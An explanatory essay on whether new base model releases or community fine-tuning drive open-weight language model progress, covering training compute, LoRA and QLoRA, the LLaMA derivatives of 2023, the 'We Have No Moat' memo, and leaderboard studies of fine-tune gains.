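# How new base model releases drive open-weight AI progress, and what that means for forecasting

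## Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. What the network learns in training is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and many others have put weights online for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

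Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and many people do. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch. Open-weight models can therefore improve through occasional, expensive releases of newly trained models or through cheap, constant reworking of existing ones. Forecasts depend heavily on which matters more. If new releases do, the date on which a capability becomes downloadable depends on the plans of a few companies, whereas progress driven by reworking would depend on many people and should look smoother.

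### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

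Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The developer may train the model to reproduce the answers in example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. Post-training produces both chat models and the newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A derivative is a model made by further training, merging or compressing a published one.

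People use "base model" loosely to mean whatever model a derivative started from. For example, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, list Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the starting point of NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron, although Meta had already post-trained it. The strict sense, a model that has only been pretrained, is the useful one here because the question is how much a new round of pretraining contributes.

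Customers using a chat model through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to the company's servers) send text and receive text back. Some companies also let customers fine-tune through the API, but the company keeps the altered weights and can change its prices or terms or retire the model. Anyone who downloads a published base checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can run it offline, inspect every layer, continue pretraining on Finnish or on source code, change the weights directly, and pass the result on, as far as the licence allows. Most importantly, they can choose the post-training from the start. Someone who downloads only the chat version inherits the developer's choices about tone, refusals and format, and has to do further training to change any that get in the way.

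### What the two stages cost

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual rule for estimating training compute. Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, another $4N$. Over the whole training run that gives

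$$C \approx 6ND$$

The rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which is small unless that text is very long. Studies also count parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the tables that turn tokens into vectors, whereas DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them, so *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) treats the two counts separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token through only some of the network, $N$ should cover only the parameters that a token passes through. These details matter little for an estimate to the nearest factor of two.

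The smallest model in Meta's Llama 2 family has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *2023, year of open LLMs* (2023). The rule gives $6 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{12} = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A machine that sustained $10^{15}$ operations a second would need 972 days.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, in a single pass. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which the same machine would finish in an hour and three quarters. Pretraining takes about 13,000 times as many operations, which is why thousands of people can fine-tune a model that one company pretrained.

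The ratio comes from a light fine-tune done in 2023, though. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can cost far more, because the model has to generate long answers and is then trained on them. As good post-training becomes more expensive, fewer outsiders can afford to do it.

### How outsiders change a model

Memory often limits fine-tuning more than computation does. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, and the standard training method keeps running averages for each one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 this way, with its 175 billion parameters, took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory.

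Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. Suppose that one of the network's weight matrices, $W_0$, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. Instead of changing them, the fine-tuner adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. The number 8 is the rank, which the fine-tuner picks. In general the correction has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) spells out with these same example values. Here that is $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$, or 1/256 of the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

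On GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 corrections to only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, the file a fine-tuner has to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training speed improved much less, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens a second per chip, because every token still passes through the whole frozen network.

That a correction with so few numbers can be enough suggests that fine-tuning mostly redirects what the base model learned in pretraining. This is only weak evidence, because Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on narrow tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, and they expected harder tasks to need more trainable parameters.

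Three other techniques come up often. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. By Hugging Face's figures, a model with 30 billion parameters takes a little under 66 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging combines the weights of several models that share an architecture, in the simplest case by averaging them, and needs no training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

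Distillation complicates the account of base models and their derivatives because it brings in something from a teacher model that was not in the base. The teacher can be a closed model that the fine-tuner reaches only through an API. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher, but can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities. Open-weight models have mostly trailed closed ones, so much of their progress consists of this spread.

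### Why nobody can recall published weights

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Weights are files that people can copy, so removing a model from Hugging Face stops casual users but doesn't affect copies on private disks or other sites. A company that runs a closed model can fix a fault for every customer at once, but people who hold an old copy of an open model may never install the fixed version. Licences also offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

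Discussion of irreversibility rightly focuses mostly on misuse, but irreversibility also affects measurement. On a fixed test, the best score among open-weight models can only stay level or rise, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model and leave its customers with a worse one. The first open-weight model to reach a given score makes that level of performance permanently available, which is why its publication date is worth forecasting.

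### The pattern of 2023, and how to test it

*The LLM Cycle* (2023), a short unsigned blog post from October of that year, describes a recurring cycle in model releases. A new base model appears and greatly improves on its predecessor. General fine-tunes follow "pretty soon" and add a slight improvement. Specialised versions for programming, for French or Chinese, and for longer documents come next, followed by merges of the existing fine-tunes. Once enough good models exist, further fine-tuning yields less, and people compete for places on a leaderboard by merging existing models. The cycle ends when everyone moves to the next base model.

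That last part is the shakiest. The post only asks whether a switch to a new base model comes next, or whether some new fine-tuning method might start things off again. Gudibande and colleagues had argued for the first answer a few months earlier: the most useful thing anyone could do for open models, they concluded, was to build better base models. As a description of one busy year the cycle is plausible enough. To be of use in forecasting it has to commit itself to claims that could turn out false, and there are three that it seems to imply:

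1. Derivatives of a base model gain most soon after its release, and less later.
2. The score of the best derivative depends mainly on its base model.
3. The open-weight lead changes hands mostly when new base models appear.

The claim about early gains would fail if improvements on one base model kept arriving at a steady rate, or if a new method applied to old weights produced a large jump late on. A fair test compares equal periods, such as the first three months and the next three. Even in a fair test, slowing gains would be only weak evidence for the claim, because they have other explanations. If fine-tuners learned nothing from one another and their scores were normally distributed, the best of ten attempts would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred about 2.5, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. At a steady rate of attempts, luck alone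 would therefore make the best score rise quickly and then flatten. Fine-tuners also abandon an old base model when a better one comes out, and gains then stop because nobody is trying. A late jump is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim than a flattening curve is for it, and the clearest tests are cases in which no better base model came out during the period.

An experiment in 2023 had already shown that fine-tuned models depend on their base model. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and two sizes of LLaMA, the Meta model behind that year's first wave of fine-tunes, on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's answers. The fine-tuned models copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, more of this broad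 imitation data improved scores little and sometimes lowered them, while a larger base model raised them steadily.

This is decent evidence, but it has two limits. First, narrow fine-tuning worked very well. About 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of a factual quiz quickly brought the models close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that quiz, so the claim should cover only broad scores. Second, the experiment tested only supervised imitation and used model size as a proxy for base model quality. It doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have done, and Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. The claim would be wrong if derivatives of a single base model differed from one another as much as the best derivatives of different base models do, or if good post-training regularly lifted a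 weaker base model above a stronger one whose developers had also put serious effort into post-training.

If derivatives of already public models repeatedly took the top open-weight score, that would count against the claim about the lead. One or two such cases would not refute it, since the claim is only that the pattern mostly holds, but one very large gain by a derivative should worry a forecaster more than several small ones.

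It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from new base models and how much from post-training. Hugging Face noted that almost every developer that published a pretrained model in 2023 published a chat version with it, so the score on release day already includes the developer's own post-training. The lead could change hands only when new base models appear, as predicted, even if most of the improvement came from post-training done before release. Separating the two requires knowing which base model each release is built on and when that base model became public, and developers do not always disclose this. As of August 2026, Blankvoort and Dingemanse's list gave the base model for both OpenAI's GPT OSS and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as "unspecified".

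## The release of LLaMA in 2023 and the first wave of fine-tunes

The large language models that outsiders could download before 2023 were weak. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, in 2022. Also in 2022, Meta released OPT, and BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM. The largest version of each had about 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, but the size didn't help much. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. GPT-NeoX scored 33.6% and a 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 26.1%, while GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Google's PaLM, which outsiders could not download, scored 69.3%.

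### LLaMA and the leak

Meta trained LLaMA at four sizes, using only public data, mostly from the web archive Common Crawl. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were trained on 1 trillion tokens, and those with 33 and 65 billion on 1.4 trillion. For the smaller models, this was far more text than DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended. That study aimed to find the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, and suggested about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues at Meta cared more about the compute needed to run a model after training, which is lower for a small model trained on more text than for a large one of the same quality. They found that the 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

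This choice suited hobbyists and university labs well. The 13-billion-parameter model ran on a single graphics chip (GPU) and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. From smallest to largest, the four models scored 35.1%, 46.9%, 57.8% and 63.4% on MMLU. Training the largest took about 1.02 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than BLOOM, so the improvement over earlier open models did not come from more GPU time.

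Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the models on 24 February as a tool for researchers. The licence excluded commercial use, and Meta decided case by case who would get the weights, as AIwire (2023) reported. Within a week, somebody posted the weights to the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article hosted by Neon Vagabond.

Meta had released only base models. Anyone who wanted a LLaMA that answered questions had to do the instruction tuning themselves, which partly explains why so many fine-tunes appeared in the following weeks. "LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" reports a single side experiment in which brief instruction tuning raised the 65-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%. Some of the early gains by outsiders were therefore ones a developer would normally have made before release.

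### Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco

Stanford released Alpaca, the first well-known derivative, on 13 March. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used 175 human-written instructions and answers to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. Five students on the team then compared Alpaca's answers blind with those of text-davinci-003. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

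With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, and the judges were Alpaca's own developers. Taori and colleagues were open about this. They also noted that Alpaca made things up, apparently more often than its teacher model did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, and LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use, so Alpaca could be used only for research.

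Vicuna followed on 30 March, trained on real conversations instead of synthetic ones. LMSYS, a group of students and academics from several universities, gathered about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT and fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the fine-tuning took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. That is 192 GPU-hours, compared with the 135,168 that Meta used to pretrain the same model.

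The group used GPT-4 to evaluate Vicuna. They wrote 80 questions in eight categories with GPT-4's help, put Vicuna's answer and a rival's answer to each question into one prompt, and had GPT-4 score both out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with a note at the asterisk calling the evaluation fun and non-scientific.

The asterisk on Vicuna's result was warranted. Its score of 92% of ChatGPT's total is a good deal further from parity than it sounds, because even untuned LLaMA, with no training in answering questions, got 74% of Vicuna's total (513 points) when the two were compared. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, at 638 beside ChatGPT's answers but 704 beside Alpaca's. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) later found that GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first in the prompt. In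 the paper's rerun of the test, Vicuna reached 98.7% of ChatGPT's score when its answer came first and 91.2% when it came second. LMSYS had already warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

Dettmers and colleagues published their own chatbot, Guanaco, in May. Their main contribution was the training method, QLoRA, which combines quantization with the low-rank corrections of Hu and colleagues. It works as follows:

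- The fine-tuner stores the frozen base model at 4 bits per weight, so that each weight takes one of 16 values. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve, and QLoRA spaces the 16 values so that about equally many weights fall on each.
- Every block of 64 weights has a scaling constant. At 32 bits these constants would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA quantizes the constants as well, which brings the cost down to 0.127 bits and saves about 3 gigabytes on a 65-billion model.
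- For each calculation, the software converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits. It passes the training signal through them but updates only the low-rank corrections, which QLoRA attaches to every layer.

Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the largest LLaMA model needed more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. QLoRA reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU, and it matched the results of full fine-tuning in tests on smaller models.

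The largest Guanaco model was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned for 24 hours on one GPU. They used about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection whose rules forbade contributors to use GPT models. On Vicuna's 80 questions, GPT-4 gave it 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, plus or minus 4.4 points. On a larger set of 953 questions, ChatGPT did very slightly better. Dettmers and colleagues reported the 99.3% figure in their abstract, where they also warned that current chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy.

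Guanaco's lead disappears when the base model is held fixed. Among 13-billion-parameter models on the same test, one that Dettmers and colleagues trained on Alpaca's data scored 69.4%, Vicuna 94.9% and Guanaco 90.4%. So the gain at this size came between the middle and the end of March, and the new recipe in May added nothing to it. Guanaco took the lead by starting from a larger LLaMA. The margins between Vicuna and the Guanaco models are about five points, and the test may have had little room left at the top, but the pattern is what we would expect from the cycle described in 2023.

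### "We Have No Moat"

Meanwhile, a memo was circulating inside Google. Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and dated it to early April. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning something that keeps competitors from taking a company's business, and that open models would overtake both. After someone shared the memo on a public Discord server, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, making clear that they disagreed with it.

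Sernau's argument starts with the leak, which gave outsiders their first capable base model. Low-rank fine-tuning then let almost anyone with an idea update a model of a popular size for around $100 in less than a day and share the result. Ten days after the date Sernau gives for the leak, the programmer Eric Wang had published code that reproduced Alpaca's training within hours on one gaming card. A few days after that, Georgi Gerganov had LLaMA running at a usable speed on a MacBook without using a GPU.

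Sernau's case depends on these improvements accumulating, and he argued that they do. One person adds instruction tuning, another adds dialogue on top, and others add reasoning or tool use. Each correction has a low rank, but the sum of many can have a high rank, so in time the community could change a model as thoroughly as full training would. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards both the old pretraining and everything people have built on it. Sernau concluded that, in the long run, small models that many people improve quickly should beat large models that one company improves slowly. He also thought customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and try to lead the open community, as Meta was now doing by accident.

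Sernau supported his argument with an analogy to image generation, where he wrote that the openly available Stable Diffusion had quickly made OpenAI's closed DALL-E irrelevant. He also gave a timeline of progress in language models. People who compared Koala, a Berkeley chatbot, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Open Assistant's model trailed ChatGPT in human preference by 48.3% to 51.7%.

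The memo is better than its reputation as a failed prophecy, but it has two weak points. The first is an accounting error in Sernau's contrast between what outsiders did with "$100 and 13B params" and what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. The outsiders did move quickly, but the $100 covers only fine-tuning, and Meta had already paid for the much more expensive pretraining. At the rate Taori and colleagues paid, at most about $4 per GPU-hour, the final pretraining run would have cost around half a million dollars for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and around $4 million for the 65-billion-parameter model. Meta also used 2,048 GPUs for about five months to develop the model family.

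The other weak point is the assumption that because updates can be added together, their gains add up too. A full-rank change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would require at least 512 rank-8 updates. Such a change could make the model better or worse, and one person's fine-tune can undo another's. Sernau's evidence that the gains were accumulating came largely from comparisons in which people or GPT-4 picked the chatbot answers they preferred.

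### What the imitation study found

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether those preferences could be trusted, and cited the memo as an example of the view they doubted. They fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of data and the size of the base model. Most of the broad data resembled Vicuna's, with about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, plus some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 from Discord bots.

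About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Their ratings soon stopped rising with more imitation data but kept rising with larger base models. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends. The crowd workers rated 70% of the answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but this figure excludes programming because Gudibande and colleagues had removed prompts that the workers could not reliably assess.

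On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the untuned LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters scored 17 and 20, while ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation training on ChatGPT's answers made the LLaMA models look more like ChatGPT but lowered their scores to 10 and 15.

The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but Gudibande and colleagues judged its answer completely inaccurate.

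They attributed this to the amount of data. The imitation set was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set, so it could hardly supply the knowledge that ChatGPT had and LLaMA lacked. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out what it already contains. Training it on answers beyond its knowledge may even do harm, because it learns to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. They therefore called for better base models, and reached the opposite conclusion from Sernau on whether companies have a moat. They argued that a company with a much stronger base model does have one, while a company that adds private fine-tuning data to a public base model is more exposed, since others can copy its model's behaviour cheaply.

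*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reports one result that fits less well with the view that progress comes mainly from better base models. Fine-tuning on 6,000 quiz-style examples raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score on Natural Questions from 17 to 22, above that of the untuned 13-billion-parameter model. The paper also warns that some benchmark questions might have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate its lead over the open models.

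The QLoRA experiments, run independently, allow a broader check. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned all four sizes of LLaMA on eight different datasets and measured MMLU each time:

| LLaMA size | Untuned | Guanaco | Best of the eight fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 |
| 13 billion | 46.9 | 46.4 | 51.4 |
| 33 billion | 57.8 | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| 65 billion | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.9 |

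The best fine-tune of each LLaMA size scored lower on MMLU than the untuned model of the next size up. The gain from the best dataset also shrank as the base model improved, from 9.4 points to half a point. Guanaco, the chatbot with 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, did slightly worse on MMLU than the LLaMA model it was tuned from. Touvron and colleagues gained 5.5 points on the 65-billion-parameter model with their own instruction tuning, so tuning can add more than half a point, but even their gain is smaller than the difference between the untuned 13-billion and 33-billion models.

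Chat ratings of the same models show nearly the opposite result. Fine-tunes of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA ranged from 48.4% to 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, while the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco reached 87%. Human raters put the smallest and largest Guanaco models within 13 rating points of each other, which means the higher-rated model would win about 52 of 100 comparisons, though their MMLU scores were 36.6 and 62.2. In 2023, then, a derivative's score depended mainly on its base model in tests of knowledge, but not in chat ratings. Sernau had relied mostly on chat ratings.

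### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, released the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a very small amount of good fine-tuning data is enough to make a capable assistant, as it should be if pretraining supplies nearly everything. They collected 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came mostly from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and they wrote most of the other 250 themselves in a consistent tone. The set had about 750,000 tokens. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had processed about 124,000 times as many tokens in pretraining as it did in all 15 passes over the set.

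Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also named LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Both started from the same base model, so the difference came from the fine-tuning data. In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better answers improved results, but adding more examples of the same kind did not necessarily help.

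LIMA proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. LIMA's results fit the hypothesis but are not strong evidence for it, because they rest on preferences between answers, and Gudibande and colleagues showed that this measure rewards style. A model that learned the format could do well in this comparison either because it already knew the facts or because few raters checked them.

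Later researchers have been cautious too. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that the early studies show that light methods can align a model to a certain degree, without establishing how superficial the change is. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody had properly defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters had therefore offered different things as evidence, namely that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt with no training are enough. Critics had exploited the same vagueness. The hypothesis also dates from before reinforcement learning for reasoning became common, and DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, is much harder to reconcile with it than any 2023 chatbot.

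A forecaster needs only the weaker claim that light fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. If that is true, the gains from fine-tuning should come quickly and then run out, and they cannot accumulate without limit in the way Sernau expected. The first months after LLaMA's release appear to fit this pattern.

### How the memo's predictions turned out

Sernau was right about access. Fine-tuning became cheap enough for individuals, and a few weeks after the memo leaked, QLoRA made this true of even the largest LLaMA. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) calls QLoRA a standard technique among LLaMA's users. Running capable models at home also became ordinary. The programmer Simon Willison noted on the day of LLaMA's release that it could run on a single GPU (Willison, 2023), and a November 2026 headline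 on his blog was about work he was doing with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on his laptop. Sernau also expected properly licensed models to replace the leaked one. Meta itself replaced it in July 2023 with Llama 2, whose licence permitted some commercial use.

Within weeks, new results supported his point that small, carefully chosen datasets work better than large ones, at least for chat. LIMA's 1,000 examples beat Alpaca's 52,000, and Guanaco's 9,000 beat a 450,000-example sample of FLAN v2, a large collection of academic tasks. On MMLU, however, FLAN v2 gave the best result at every model size.

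Sernau expected accumulated fine-tunes to make a full retraining look wasteful, and this prediction, the most important one for open-weight progress, was wrong. Meta stood to gain most from the free work on LLaMA, but it pretrained Llama 2 from scratch and published it less than five months after the first release. Fine-tuners then started again on the new base model. Derivatives kept climbing a public leaderboard, but they were built on successive base models. Small models did not win in the long run either, since the leading open-weight releases of 2026 are very large.

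Sernau's commercial prediction is harder to judge. He said that people would not pay for a closed model when a free one was comparable in quality. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell access to closed models in 2026, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because the best open models have mostly trailed the best closed ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge, in an interview that TechYes reposted, that he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. Sernau's broadest claim, that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance, had no date, so no evidence up to 2026 can strictly refute it.

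## Thousands of fine-tunes on one leaderboard: how much the base model decides

The QLoRA experiments covered eight fine-tunes of each LLaMA model, all made by one team with one method. Testing whether the base model matters as much when thousands of people compete, each with their own data and methods, requires a far larger collection of models scored on the same tests. The best such collection is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could submit a model with public weights, and Hugging Face ran the same benchmarks on every submission with the same software. The leaderboard opened in 2023 and quickly became the standard ranking for open models, according to *benchmarks 201*, Latent Space's interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models before archiving the leaderboard.

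The first version averaged scores on six benchmarks, which tested grade-school science (ARC), everyday common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), exam knowledge (MMLU), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, Hugging Face switched in June 2024 to six new benchmarks meant to be more difficult and harder to game. It retired the second version in March 2025. The two main studies of the leaderboard use different versions.

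### How quickly derivatives improved

Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, collected the results from the leaderboard's first version and added the information on each model's page about its base model, data and contributors. Disclosure was voluntary, so many entries lacked some of this information. Some developers had also replaced one model with another under the same name, which left several scores for a single page. In those cases, they kept the best score.

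More than 300 entries listed Mistral 7B as their base model, and more than 200 listed Llama 3. Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in September 2023, and Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. When a popular developer published a new base model, much of the experimentation moved to it, though Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models attracted far less.

To measure improvement, Vake and colleagues took the fine-tunes that had a higher average score than their base model and plotted the gains against the number of days since the base model's release. They left out merges because they could not tell whose work a merge's score reflected. Many merges named only one of their parents or none, and some combined earlier merges, so the same base model was included several times. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the kind of model that was spreading fastest in 2024. The 2023 blog post that described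 the cycle placed merging near the end of the cycle, so these data would miss any late rise that merges produced.

Fine-tunes of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved on it by more than 10% within days. Those of Mistral 7B and the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gained about 15%, but took much longer. Fine-tuning hardly improved the Phi models, perhaps because Microsoft had already optimised them thoroughly. To adjust for each base model's popularity, Vake and colleagues also divided the gains by the logarithm of the number of derivatives. On this measure, fine-tuners seemed to run out of most useful approaches about a month after a release, though scores kept rising more slowly.

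This is what we would expect from the cycle, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the curves cover very different lengths of time. The results table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* ends in June 2024, when Llama 3 had been public for about two months, Mistral 7B for nine and LLaMA for sixteen. With more time, the derivatives of Llama 3 might also have reached 15%.

Luck alone would also produce a curve of this shape for the best score over many attempts. If people submitted 30 derivatives a month for ten months, with scores scattered in a bell curve around the base model's own, about 70% of the total gain in the best score would come in the first month.

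Dividing by the logarithm of the number of derivatives does not solve this. If the number is a single total for each base model, the division changes the curve's height but not its shape. If it is a running count, the division overcorrects, and in the example the adjusted gain falls by about a sixth between the first month and the tenth. So "about a month" is best treated as a rough description of the chart.

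A better reason to expect a fast start is that fine-tuners can reuse their work. Someone who has prepared a dataset and training scripts for one base model can apply them to the next within days, and about half of the models on the leaderboard came from 200 of its 1,829 authors. Vake and colleagues also found that the model size needed for a given score kept falling, which they credited largely to well-funded developers releasing better base models.

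### A boundary for each amount of compute

The best score among post-trained models tends to rise with the number of attempts. To avoid this problem, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the "capability boundary", the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. If twice as many people fine-tune a model in the same ways as before, the best score will probably go up, but the boundary should stay the same.

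Ignoring the very top scores also helps because some of them are suspicious. A derivative of Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The next best derivatives of the same base model reached 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they noted that when someone finds a widely useful method, other people's models usually improve too.

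Most of their data came from the second version of the leaderboard. They added about 2,400 models that they evaluated themselves in the same way, with releases up to March 2026. For each model they estimated the pretraining compute of its base, $C$, so all derivatives of one base model share the same value. With $z = \log_{10} C$, the boundary has the form

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}$$

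This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It starts near a floor of $y_0$, can rise by at most $L$, and climbs more steeply for larger $\beta$. Because $\beta$ cannot be negative, the curve never falls as compute grows.

Ordinary curve fitting would draw this line through the middle of the scores. To get a line near the top, Zhang and colleagues used a lopsided penalty called pinball loss, here without the slight smoothing they applied. A model with score $y$ adds

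$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0.98\,(y - q) & \text{if } y > q \\ 0.02\,(q - y) & \text{if } y \le q \end{cases}$$

The fit penalizes a model above the line 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the line settles where about one model in fifty remains above. At that height, raising the line slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 per unit of rise for each of the 2% of models above and increases it by 0.02 for each of the 98% below, so the two changes cancel out.

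The boundary in the table is $10^{24}$ operations, a little more than the $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ that Meta used to pretrain the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at $10^{24}$ operations | Gain from post-training | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 82.8% | Large | Moved early on |
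| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks of many kinds | 70.0% | Small | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam knowledge, with more answer options than MMLU | 56.3% | Small | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Large | No |
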